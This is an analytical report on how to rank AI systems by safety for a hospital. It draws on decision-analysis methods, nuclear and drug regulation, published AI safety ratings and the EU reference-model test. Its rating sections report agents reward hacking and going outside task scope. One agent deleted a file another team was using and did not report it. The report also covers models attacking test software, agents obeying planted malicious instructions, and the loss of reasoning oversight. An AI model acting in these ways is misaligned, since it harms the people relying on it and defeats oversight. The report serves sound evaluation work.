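None of the four models in the worked example dominates another. Li and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had unsafe rates of 0.06 on AgentHarm, 1.00 on AgentDojo and 0.45 on ODCV-Bench. Claude, GPT-5.4 and Qwen each did at least as well as Gemini on every test and better on at least one. Any buyer who accepts these three tests and the printed results should rank all three models above Gemini, whatever the buyer's values. Grok and Gemini can't be ranked against each other this way, because Grok did better on AgentDojo and worse on the other two.

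A difference of one case can prevent one system from dominating another. Claude does not dominate GPT-5.4 only because it failed one more AgentHarm task. An assessor could treat differences of one or two cases as ties, which would rank Claude above GPT-5.4. The assessor would have to announce this tolerance in advance and apply it to every pair, since choosing it after seeing the results would let the assessor produce the ranking it wanted.

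Some of these conclusions also depend on whether the AgentDojo scale is the right way round, which is doubtful. An error there would matter more than any disagreement about values. If the scale is inverted, Claude and GPT-5.4 still dominate Gemini, because all three have the same AgentDojo rate, but Qwen no longer does. Grok would be worse than Qwen, Claude and GPT-5.4 on every test, so no choice of weights could rank it above them.

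When no system is best on every criterion, the assessor can try many combinations of weights and count how often each system ranks first. Medical researchers call this kind of method stochastic multi-criteria acceptability analysis, and PROTECT, a European research consortium on drug safety, lists it alongside MCDA as a way to model benefits and risks. If every combination of weights on the three raw rates is equally likely, Qwen ranks as the safest of the four models in 67 percent of cases, Claude in 30 percent, Grok in 3 percent and GPT-5.4 in 0.5 percent.

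Comparing the models in pairs gives the assessor more to work with:

| Pair | Share of weightings in which the first is safer |
|---|---|
| Qwen and Grok | 97 percent |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 86 percent |
| Qwen and GPT-5.4 | 81 percent |
| Claude and Grok | 76 percent |
| GPT-5.4 and Grok | 73 percent |
| Qwen and Claude | 70 percent |

If the assessor publishes only orderings that hold in at least 95 percent of weightings, the result is a partial order that ranks Qwen as safer than Grok and leaves the other five pairs unranked. An unranked pair may mean only that readers with different priorities would order the two models differently, so the assessor should also publish the share of weightings in which each ordering holds.

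These percentages are not probabilities that one model is safer. They depend on treating extreme weights, such as 98 percent on one test, as no less likely than moderate ones. A panel can often rule out the extremes without agreeing on exact figures. If members agree only that each test deserves a weight of at least 0.2, Qwen comes first in about 95 percent of the remaining combinations and Grok in none. Agreeing on that minimum does far more to settle the ranking than debating whether a weight should be 0.30 or 0.35. The assessor should also vary the measured rates within their confidence intervals, because a result that holds under every choice of weights can still depend on one or two failures.

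Outranking with a veto gives a different partial order. Suppose the tests have equal weights, a model needs two-thirds of the weight to outrank another, and any gap above 0.45 triggers a veto. Qwen then outranks the other three models. Claude and GPT-5.4 outrank each other, so they tie. Both do better than Grok on two tests, but their AgentDojo rates are 0.60 worse, so the veto leaves them unranked against it. With a veto threshold of 0.65, both would rank above Grok. Anyone who uses a veto has to defend the threshold as carefully as the weights, preferably by explaining what harm a gap of that size would cause.

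### Nuclear energy systems

The IAEA's project ran from 2014 to 2017 and involved experts from 16 countries. It compared whole energy systems on cost, waste, safety, resistance to weapons proliferation and other criteria, so its total scores are not safety rankings. But its case studies show how the method works when the designs have little in common.

A Romanian team compared two generations of CANDU, a reactor that uses heavy water, with a lead-cooled fast reactor still under development. The team scored 18 indicators and grouped them under cost, performance and acceptability. The IAEA reports that the lead-cooled reactor came first under all three sets of weights the team tried, which gave cost 50, 40 or 30 percent. However, all three sets gave 20 percent to acceptability, which includes the maturity of the technology, so the team did not test the weight that a cautious buyer would be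 most likely to change.

In a Thai study, coal scored 0.468 and nuclear power 0.412 when acceptability had a weight of 0.7 and economics 0.3. Nuclear power moved ahead once the weight on acceptability fell below about 0.4. The team could therefore show the Thai government where a change in priorities would change the choice, which is more useful than only naming a winner.

The IAEA found that different methods of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) usually gave similar rankings when analysts applied them correctly. Choosing weights was a bigger problem than choosing a method. Two groups of experts using the same method could reach different rankings because they disagreed about priorities, and swing weighting could produce quite different weights from pairwise comparison. Participants valued the discussion more than the overall scores. They could trace a score back to its indicators and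 show a decision-maker where two designs differed. The evidence for this is mostly the participants' own opinion, since the studies were trials and did not represent official plans.

IAEA's *Comparative Evaluation of Nuclear Energy System Options* (2023) describes a later project that extended the approach to screen out weak options and test uncertainty more thoroughly. An Armenian study in that report includes a search for options that dominate others.

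### New medicines

The EMA ran its field tests between October 2010 and February 2011 at national drug agencies in France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany and Spain. Each agency chose a drug under review at the time. A facilitator then spent one day building an MCDA model with four to six people, including clinical assessors and experts on the disease.

The participants spent much of the day finding out what the numbers meant. According to the EMA, definitions and data were scattered across several documents, and the assessment reports often did not define their measurement scales precisely, so the participants had to search the web. Assessors of AI systems should expect at least as much of this work.

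Participants filled in a 20-item questionnaire before and after the workshop, comparing their usual process with the modelling session. On average they rated the modelling higher on every item. They particularly liked being able to test different viewpoints and see how uncertainty affected the result, according to EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 4 report* (2012). These ratings give MCDA only limited support, because at most 30 people took part and the people who ran the workshops also wrote the report. The models also had no effect on the actual reviews, so nobody could tell whether MCDA would have led to better decisions about the five drugs.

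The EMA team concluded that a full MCDA model would be most useful in difficult or contentious cases, where it is unclear whether the benefits outweigh the risks. For those cases it proposed a coloured bar chart showing how far each criterion's weight can move before the overall result changes. A red bar means that a shift of less than 5 points out of 100 would change the result, yellow means 5 to 15 points, and green means more than 15. A criterion gets no bar if no change to its weight could alter the result.

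In the worked example, the chart for Qwen's first place would have green bars for AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench and no bar for AgentHarm. The chart is easier to read than a list of percentages, but it only shows the effect of changing one weight at a time, so it can miss a combination of small changes that would put Claude first.

For wider use, the EMA team recommended a simpler tool, the Effects Table. It lists each important benefit and side effect with a definition, the unit of measurement, the results for the drug and its comparators, and any remaining uncertainties. It has no weights or total score. In the table for the imaginary arthritis drug, 28 patients on the higher dose contract tuberculosis, compared with 5 on the lower dose, but the higher dose prevents slightly more joint damage. A doctor can see that neither dose is better in every respect and judge the trade-off for a particular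 patient.

The hospital could ask the assessor for the same kind of table, with a row for each hazard and a column for each of A, B and C. The hospital would need a weighted model only if the table left a close choice between systems that had already met its safety limits.

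## What published safety ratings have measured

The hospital could also look for an existing comparison. Several organisations publish safety ratings of AI companies or models, and they don't agree on which is best. In July 2026 Anthropic had the highest grade in a widely reported rating of companies. In December an OpenAI model had the lowest cheating rate in a new rating of models. Both results can be right, because the raters measured different things. But none of these ratings measures a system's overall safety or its effect on patients, so the hospital would have to find out what each rater judged, what evidence it used, and how it combined the results.

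### How 37 indicators become one grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, mostly from documents the companies had published, and five companies also answered a survey. The staff sorted the indicators into six domains and sent the evidence to seven outside experts, who gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the letters to numbers (a B is 3.0 and a C is 2.0), averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains.

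| Company | Overall score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Current Harms grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F |

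The institute seems to round scores down, so a small difference can change the letter grade. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C, missing another C+ by 0.02.

Each expert decides how much each indicator matters within a domain, and the six domains then count equally. Weighting the domains equally is also a choice, and it affects how much each indicator counts. Information Sharing has ten indicators and Governance and Accountability has four, so an expert who weighted the indicators equally within each domain would give each governance indicator about 4 percent of the overall grade and each information-sharing indicator less than 2 percent.

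The order of the top three companies hardly depends on the domain weights, because Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's. OpenAI is slightly ahead of Anthropic on Risk Assessment, but both get a C+. The weights matter more for lower-ranked companies. Going by the letter grades, Z.ai would overtake Meta if Current Harms had more than about 44 percent of the weight and the other domains shared the rest. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01, even though Alibaba's letter grades are equal or better in all six domains. That order must come from differences hidden by rounding, and it is not a good reason to choose one company over the other.

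### Why xAI fell from fourth to seventh

xAI fell from fourth place in December 2025 to seventh in July, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. In December both had a D, as did Z.ai and DeepSeek, so the places in the middle of the table separated companies with the same letter grade.

Between the two editions, Meta published a more detailed safety framework. In the later edition, the experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but they had less evidence about the company because it did not return the survey this time. The institute also added two indicators, on how companies respond to safety incidents and on military use of their AI, and one new expert joined the panel.

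A reader can't tell how much of xAI's fall came from each change. The institute could show this by publishing a second score based only on the 35 older indicators. The institute also keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C average came from all Cs or from a mix of Bs and Ds.

### A company's grade and a system's safety

Only four of the 37 indicators report how a company's models scored on safety benchmarks. All four are among the nine indicators in the Current Harms domain. If the experts weighted those nine equally, the benchmark results would make up 4/9 of one of the six domains, or about 7 percent of the overall grade.

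Most of the other indicators concern what the company does or discloses, such as whether it protects whistleblowers, publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, and supports safety regulation. Some of this matters to a hospital, because a company that reports incidents promptly is more likely to warn its customers about a faulty update. But a B for governance is very weak evidence about whether a particular model confuses milligrams with grams.

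Companies also get lower grades for disclosing little, whatever their reason. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. A careful company that publishes little could therefore rank below a less careful one that publishes a lot. The lower grade would reflect missing evidence rather than harm, though it may still be fair, since customers can't rely on precautions that nobody outside the company has seen.

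### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan, a start-up that tests and secures AI systems, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker rates individual models by running them. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Cheating here includes crossing a boundary to get a job done, and an agent that tidies up a hospital's medication records could well do the same.

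OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. The highest rates were 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, but the Future of Life Institute's index gives Google a single grade, a C, so a buyer who chose by that grade could end up with either model.

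The average over scenarios can also hide whether an agent's cheating is concentrated in a few of them. An agent that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4 percent, and so does an agent that cheats 4 percent of the time in all 25. The hospital could use the first agent safely if it didn't give that agent one kind of task. Gray Swan publishes results for each test environment, so a buyer can check where an agent cheats.

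Small differences between the leading models are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, and Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for it. If the interval for Fable 5.2 is about as wide, the data only weakly support ranking it above Gemini 4 Neon. The data clearly show, however, that both models cheat much less than Grok 4.7.

Anthropic leads the experts' rating and OpenAI leads Gray Swan's, but these results don't contradict each other because the ratings measured different things. The experts judged company practices up to June, while Gray Swan tested models released in November. Anthropic could easily have the better safety framework while its newest model cheats slightly more often than OpenAI's. Gray Swan's own benchmarks also have different leaders, and Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on prompt injection.

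### Government comparisons of models

AISI, the British institute, has also measured cheating, and on that measure the order of the two companies is reversed. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, where it may attack only some targets. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke a rule, for example by attacking the software that ran the test. An automated monitor read the runs and misses some cases, so the rates are lower bounds.

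Every model sometimes tried to cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the same tests, adds 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Both Anthropic models cheated less often than the three OpenAI models.

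This comes closer to a real conflict with Gray Swan's result, since both organisations measured cheating. But AISI tested older models, and only on hacking tasks. Some of the gaps it found are also small. GPT-5.5 tried to cheat in 54 of 475 runs. If Opus 4.7 had as many runs, its rate means it tried in about 43, and chance alone would produce a gap of that size fairly often. AISI also lacked full access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so its monitor may have missed some of their attempts, which would make the true gap larger. The two sets of results give no reason to think that either company's models always cheat less.

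AISI's most recent report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026), describes a test of whether three OpenAI models could break unaided into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and AISI warns that the results do not reflect public use. The model with Gray Swan's lowest cheating rate is therefore also among the most capable at hacking that AISI has tested. This matters to a hospital mainly if somebody could bypass the safeguards.

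The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares Chinese models with American ones. In September 2025 NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI later reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models and would help develop software exploits, but appeared harder to hijack than other Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

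CAISI adds that anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own computers can get round its safeguards, so the rated system is different from the one a hospital would run. A hospital that bought access from Z.ai would get the safeguards as part of the product, but one that downloaded the model to keep patient records in the building would have to protect the safeguards itself.

A published score can rest on little evidence. In a preliminary comparison, CAISI estimated the hacking ability of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The scores for rival models came from more tasks in more areas, so CAISI gave Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval, which a ranking alone doesn't show.

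| Rater | What it rates | Evidence | How it combines the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Companies | Published documents, news reports, survey answers and some benchmark scores | Experts weigh the indicators, and the six domains count equally |
| Gray Swan | Models, many of them running as agents | Its own private tests | For cheating, 25 scenarios count equally |
| AISI | Models doing hacking tasks | Runs read by an automated monitor | Share of runs with an attempt to cheat |
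| CAISI | Chinese models beside American ones | Benchmarks, attacks and tests of safeguards | Separate findings on safeguards |

### Disagreement among other raters

Researchers have studied disagreement among raters for longer in other fields. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance performance. Correlations between pairs of agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

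They then sorted more than 700 indicators into common categories and divided the disagreement into differences of scope, measurement and weight. Agencies differ in scope when one includes a topic, such as lobbying, that another leaves out. They differ in measurement when they assess the same topic differently, as when one judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by court cases. They differ in weight when they disagree about how much each topic matters. Measurement accounted for 56 percent of the disagreement, scope for 38 percent and weight for 6 percent.

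The small share for weights is surprising, because changing the weights can easily reorder the four models in the worked ranking. That ranking combined only three tests with very different results, so the 6 percent may not carry over to AI. Still, the figure gives assessors a reason to spend more time checking measurements than debating weights. The Future of Life Institute and Gray Swan differ mostly in scope. Gray Swan and AISI differ in measurement, because both measure cheating but define and detect it differently. Automated judges on benchmarks also disagree in this way.

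Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to score it higher on individual topics. The AI Safety Index may have the same weakness, because an expert can grade one company in several domains. Anthropic led five of the six domains. It may have earned all five leads, or a good impression in one domain may have raised its grades in others. The individual grades would help outsiders test this.

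*National Hospital Ratings Systems Share Few Common Scores and May Generate Confusion Instead of Clarity* (Austin et al., 2015) compared four national ratings of hospitals in the United States. Of the 844 hospitals rated as high performers by at least one system, only 10 percent were rated as high performers by any of the others, and none by all four.

Raters can reply that they measured different things. *U.S. News & World Report* looked for the best hospitals for the most difficult cases, while the Leapfrog Group and *Consumer Reports* scored safety. A hospital can be very good at treating rare cancers and poor at preventing infections, so a patient who needs cancer surgery and one who needs a hip replacement might reasonably use different lists. The same defence works for AI ratings, where Anthropic came first in one and OpenAI in another.

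The defence is weaker when two raters say they are measuring the same thing, as Leapfrog and *Consumer Reports* did. It also depends on readers knowing what each rater measured. "AI Safety Index" is a broad name for a rating based mostly on company practices, and a newspaper that uses it to call Anthropic the "safest AI company" will lead many readers to think that experts have compared the products.

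Agreement would not prove the ratings right, either. The main credit-rating agencies' ratings have correlations above 0.9, far higher than those of the sustainability agencies, yet these agencies agreed on top ratings for many of the mortgage securities that failed in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. The banks that issued those securities had paid for the ratings.

### Who pays the raters

Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers companies findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". The firm could therefore lose a customer by publishing a harsh result.

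It also has a personal tie to OpenAI, the company ranked first. Zico Kolter is Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, according to its *Research-First AI Security*, and he chairs the committee that oversees safety and security at OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. There is no evidence that this affected the results, and ties to Gray Swan don't guarantee a company a good score. Gray Swan is developing benchmarks with Nvidia, yet an Nvidia model did worst on prompt injection, with a 94.3 percent chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed. But Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. It could let an independent team rerun a sample of the tests under a confidentiality agreement.

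The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the forum's members share donors and staff with the industry they evaluate. In a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1 overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also doesn't address the risk that evaluators who write critical reports may not be invited back.

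Disclosure helps with part of this. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, reports that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. Transluce takes no money that would give a funder editorial control, and it has carried out no paid evaluations. If it ranks Anthropic above a rival, readers can take those figures into account. Bak-Coleman's point about access is harder to address, though evaluators sometimes criticise their hosts, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

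A rater can be independent of the industry and still not be neutral. The Future of Life Institute chose its panel for expertise and a lack of conflicts of interest, but it also campaigns on AI policy. One of its indicators records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A reader who opposes the ban can't recalculate the grades without that indicator, because the experts graded whole domains. Government testers have interests too. CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones.

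### Who chooses the evidence

A developer can influence a rating by deciding what to publish. To address this, CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading American models twice, first on benchmarks from DeepSeek's own report and then on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not included. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure that a mistake in its own set-up was not lowering the results. These were tests of ability, but an assessor could do the same for safety. If one system beats another only on tests that its own developer selected, the assessor should not rank it higher.

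Companies can also change their behaviour to suit a rating. The Future of Life Institute encourages this in its web summary, which lists ways to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of its recommendations are difficult, such as that Anthropic restore its commitments to pause development. But Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, for example, could raise their grades by publishing a whistleblowing policy, which wouldn't change how their models behave.

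A published policy can still do some good if employees use it, and at least once the experts considered a company's conduct as well as its documents. They found Meta's whistleblowing policy to be of reasonable quality, but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Such practices are much harder to grade than documents because outsiders usually learn about them from journalists.

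Developers can also train their models to do well on a benchmark. Private test items make this harder, but a company can write its own versions of the cache task and train on those. Gray Swan could check for this by adding new kinds of scenario each time it runs the benchmark and comparing results on the new and old ones. If a model's cheating rate fell from 20 percent to 2 percent on the old scenarios but was still 15 percent on the new ones, most of the improvement would be limited to the old scenarios.

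### Auditors hired by the companies

Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. The deadline implements voluntary commitments they signed in September.

The largest gap in the Future of Life Institute's evidence is that nobody checks what companies say about themselves. Auditors could fill this gap. They might be able to confirm that a safety team exists, that it can delay a release, and that the company investigates the incidents it records. It is uncertain whether outsiders get enough access to do this. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) had already questioned in October whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation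 would create meaningful oversight.

The arrangement has some of the weaknesses of credit ratings, since each company hires its own auditor. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. Until then, one auditor might read every incident report from the past year while another interviews a few managers, and both could call the result an audit. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai are not among the six, so the audits will add nothing about the companies on which the institute had some of its weakest evidence.

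The audits would be more useful for comparison if all six auditors had to answer the same questions and publish their answers. An auditor could report how many serious incidents a company recorded in a year, how long it took to tell customers about them, and how often it released a model over its safety team's objections. A hospital could use those figures to choose between suppliers, but it would still need its own tests to find out which model drafts fewer dangerous orders.

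## Using a fixed standard or a reference system instead of a ranking

The hospital can't learn from any published rating which system is safest for its patients, but it may not need a ranking. Regulators of dangerous technologies rarely rank the designs they approve. Some check each design against a fixed standard. Others check whether it is at least as safe as a reference system, an older system they have already accepted. A fixed standard works best for deciding whether to allow a system, while a reference system works best for deciding whether an update may replace an earlier version. Neither method helps a buyer much in choosing among systems that have all passed.

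### Why the NRC does not compare reactors

The NRC told Romney Duffey in March 2026 that the requirements of Part 53 are "not intended to establish reactor safety by comparison". This is long-standing policy. Each applicant must show that its own plant is safe by analysing possible accidents, choosing equipment and controls to deal with them, and taking account of the site and staffing. If the applicant meets all the requirements, the NRC has enough to find, as the law requires, that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety.

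That finding is a yes or a no, so the regulator does not need to know which of two plants is safer. The regulator also has no single quantity to rank them by. The NRC told other commenters that no one requirement decides whether a plant is "safe enough", and its regulations do not define "adequate protection". Part 53 includes one dose that applies to every applicant, 25 rem in the analysis of design-basis accidents, but the NRC describes that figure as a design tool and warns against reading it as an acceptable dose.

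Judging each plant separately lets a regulator license the first reactor of its kind, when there is nothing similar to compare it with. It also means a new applicant can't change the verdict on a plant that has already passed. Under some scoring methods, by contrast, adding a third system to a ranking can reverse the order of the other two.

Deciding how strict the standard should be still involves comparison. One commenter worried that vague risk metrics would make it harder to keep new reactors as safe as existing ones, and the NRC replied that the rule would ensure "a level of safety that is comparable to the existing fleet". In its 1986 safety goals, the NRC also compared the risk from reactors with the other risks in people's lives. AI has no fleet with decades of operating records, so a fixed limit for a medication system would be harder to justify. The hospital could start with the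 rate of medication errors it had before it used any AI.

### One set of principles for two reactors

Britain's Generic Design Assessment applied one fixed standard to rival nuclear reactor designs at the same time. In this process, regulators examine a design before a company commits to building it on a particular site. They started with four designs in 2007, and two dropped out. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), the UK EPR, from the French companies EDF and AREVA, completed the assessment in 2012, and the AP1000, from the American company Westinghouse, completed it in 2017. The AP1000 assessment included a pause of several years.

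The UK EPR and the AP1000 are both pressurised water reactors, but they protect the core differently. The UK EPR has four sets of safety equipment, called trains, each in a separate building and each able to shut down and cool the reactor without the others. The AP1000 relies on gravity and compressed gas to push cooling water from tanks once a few valves open. Westinghouse claimed that operators would not need to act in the accidents the plant was designed for. If the core melts through the UK EPR's reactor vessel, a "core-catcher" underneath holds the molten material. In the AP1000, water floods the outside of the vessel to keep the molten material inside.

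Regulators judged both reactor designs against the same safety principles, which they had revised in 2006. Each designer had to show that its design could shut down the reactor, cool it and contain the radioactivity, and that if one part failed, another could do the same job. Regulators examined the main safety claims, then the arguments for them, then a sample of the detailed evidence.

In December 2011 both designs received an interim acceptance. Regulators were largely satisfied, but would not allow safety-related construction of the nuclear part of either plant until the designers had resolved a list of issues. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Summary of the detailed design assessment of the Electricité de France SA* (2011) reports 31 issues for the UK EPR, and its *Summary of the detailed design assessment of the Westinghouse Electric Company LLC* (2011) reports 51 for the AP1000.

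### What the lists of issues could and could not show

The issues do not establish that the UK EPR was safer. The regulator warned in both reports that the issues "should not be interpreted as a negative regulatory view" of the design, and its findings on internal hazards, such as fires and floods inside the site, show why.

For the AP1000, the Office for Nuclear Regulation raised six issues about these hazards. One was the need for better evidence that barriers would stop a fire from affecting more than one train, and another concerned hydrogen in the battery rooms. Yet it found the layout clear and logical, and expected the issues to be fairly straightforward to address. Westinghouse believed the gaps came largely from differences between American and British regulation. For the UK EPR, the Office for Nuclear Regulation praised EDF and AREVA for acting early on its comments, but found places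 where the four trains were not fully separated and the designers relied on extra barriers and distance.

Some of the AP1000's issues may therefore reflect Westinghouse's inexperience with British safety cases more than weaknesses in its reactor. One issue arose because the company's revised safety report came too late for anyone to assess. Each design's total also includes an issue regulators raised about learning from the Fukushima accident of March 2011.

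The totals also depend on where the regulators looked. They chose their samples partly from what they had learned about each design in earlier steps, so they did not examine the same things in both. A weak area produces no issues if nobody samples it. The two counts are therefore not comparable, even though the regulators spent about £23 million on each assessment. The completion dates are no better as a guide, because the AP1000's five extra years include the pause.

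An outsider could reasonably infer that either reactor might be suitable for Britain once its designer had resolved the issues. The reports also showed where each safety case needed more work. But a person living near a proposed site could not tell which reactor was less likely to harm them. For that, they would need risk estimates for both reactors, calculated by the same method. EDF and AREVA claimed that the UK EPR's core would melt a tenth as often as the cores of plants then in operation, but they did not compare it with the AP1000.

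An assessor of AI systems could define what it has assessed in the way these regulators do. Each designer had to freeze its design at a set date, so everyone knew which version the verdict covered. The regulators also name the result according to how much they have examined. Under the 2019 guidance, a developer that submits only part of a design can receive a "GDA Statement" but not a full acceptance. The Office for Nuclear Regulation gives a distinctive safety system submitted by itself as an example of a scope too narrow for a balanced assessment. The gate in the hospital's system C is such a system, and a certificate for the gate alone could lead buyers to assume that it also covered the language model.

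Time is a bigger obstacle, because the guidance allows about four years for a full assessment and an AI developer might release dozens of versions in that period. Using a reference system is faster, because the developer only has to show that a new version is no more dangerous than one already accepted.

### The EU test for "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues and released in July 2025, sets lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning those advanced enough to cause harm on a large scale. The code is voluntary, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as guidance to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act.

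The developer first has to find a reference. That model must either have gone on the market before the chapter came out, or have completed a full risk assessment with acceptable results and a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer also has to know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

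1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error and small gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, including in architecture or safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to expect a rise.

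The developer has to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or take on the full duties.

A lower score counts as safer because these benchmarks appear to measure dangerous abilities. This scoring is reasonable if the risk is that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, but it would be a poor test for the hospital, where a less capable model might misread more notes.

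A model qualifies separately for each risk. The code lists four that every developer must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. For each risk where the model qualifies, the developer does not have to bring in independent evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer also does not have to update its report every six months, as developers otherwise must for their most capable models. Developers of qualifying models do not have to publish a summary of their reports. They must still run their own evaluations, monitor the model, report serious incidents and justify to the AI Office why it qualifies.

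Lifting these duties saves work on models that add little risk. But outsiders would need independent tests and published summaries to compare one company's model with another's. A developer can therefore avoid producing this evidence by privately comparing its new model with its own older one.

### Whether a different architecture could qualify

The code doesn't disqualify a model for having a different architecture from the reference model, but the developer has to consider whether the difference could raise the risk. Suppose a company's accepted model writes out its reasoning, and staff monitor that text for signs of trouble. A new model gets the same benchmark scores but reasons internally, without writing anything out. The new model might well qualify with respect to the risk of helping a novice build a weapon, but it probably should not qualify with respect to loss of control, because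 staff would lose one way of noticing that it was planning to evade them. Samwald and colleagues elsewhere list less readable reasoning as something the AI Office may need to know about, since it affects how well safeguards work.

The third condition may be too easy for an unfamiliar design to meet, because it covers known differences and foreseeable effects, and people know least about the newest architectures. Attackers have spent years finding weaknesses in transformers, while the developer of a new architecture may foresee no problem because nobody has looked for one. The safety margin should cover this lack of knowledge, but the code's examples of what it covers are measurement errors and incomplete information about the reference model.

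Finding a reference could be harder than meeting the conditions. The code assumes that developers know enough about their own models, and about any other model if they have its weights and everything else needed for a full assessment. A new company has no earlier model of its own and usually can't inspect a competitor's, so it would probably have to use a model whose weights anyone can download and learn enough about how it works. Most developers will compare their new models with their old ones, so the test will rarely show whether one company's model is safer than another's.

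### Precedents from rail, medical devices and drugs

French railways use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. Because only overall safety has to match, engineers can accept more of one kind of accident in return for fewer of another. For example, a driverless metro could be allowed a few more injuries at the doors if it prevented enough collisions. The hospital could likewise accept more missed allergies in return for fewer overdoses, but it would have to judge how harmful each is, as it would with a weighted score.

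EU railway law also lets engineers judge a new system against a reference, but the reference must have proved acceptably safe in use, still qualify for approval today, and have similar functions and operating conditions to the new system. The AI code is less strict about models from before July 2025, which can serve as references without a full assessment unless the developer has reason to think them unsafe.

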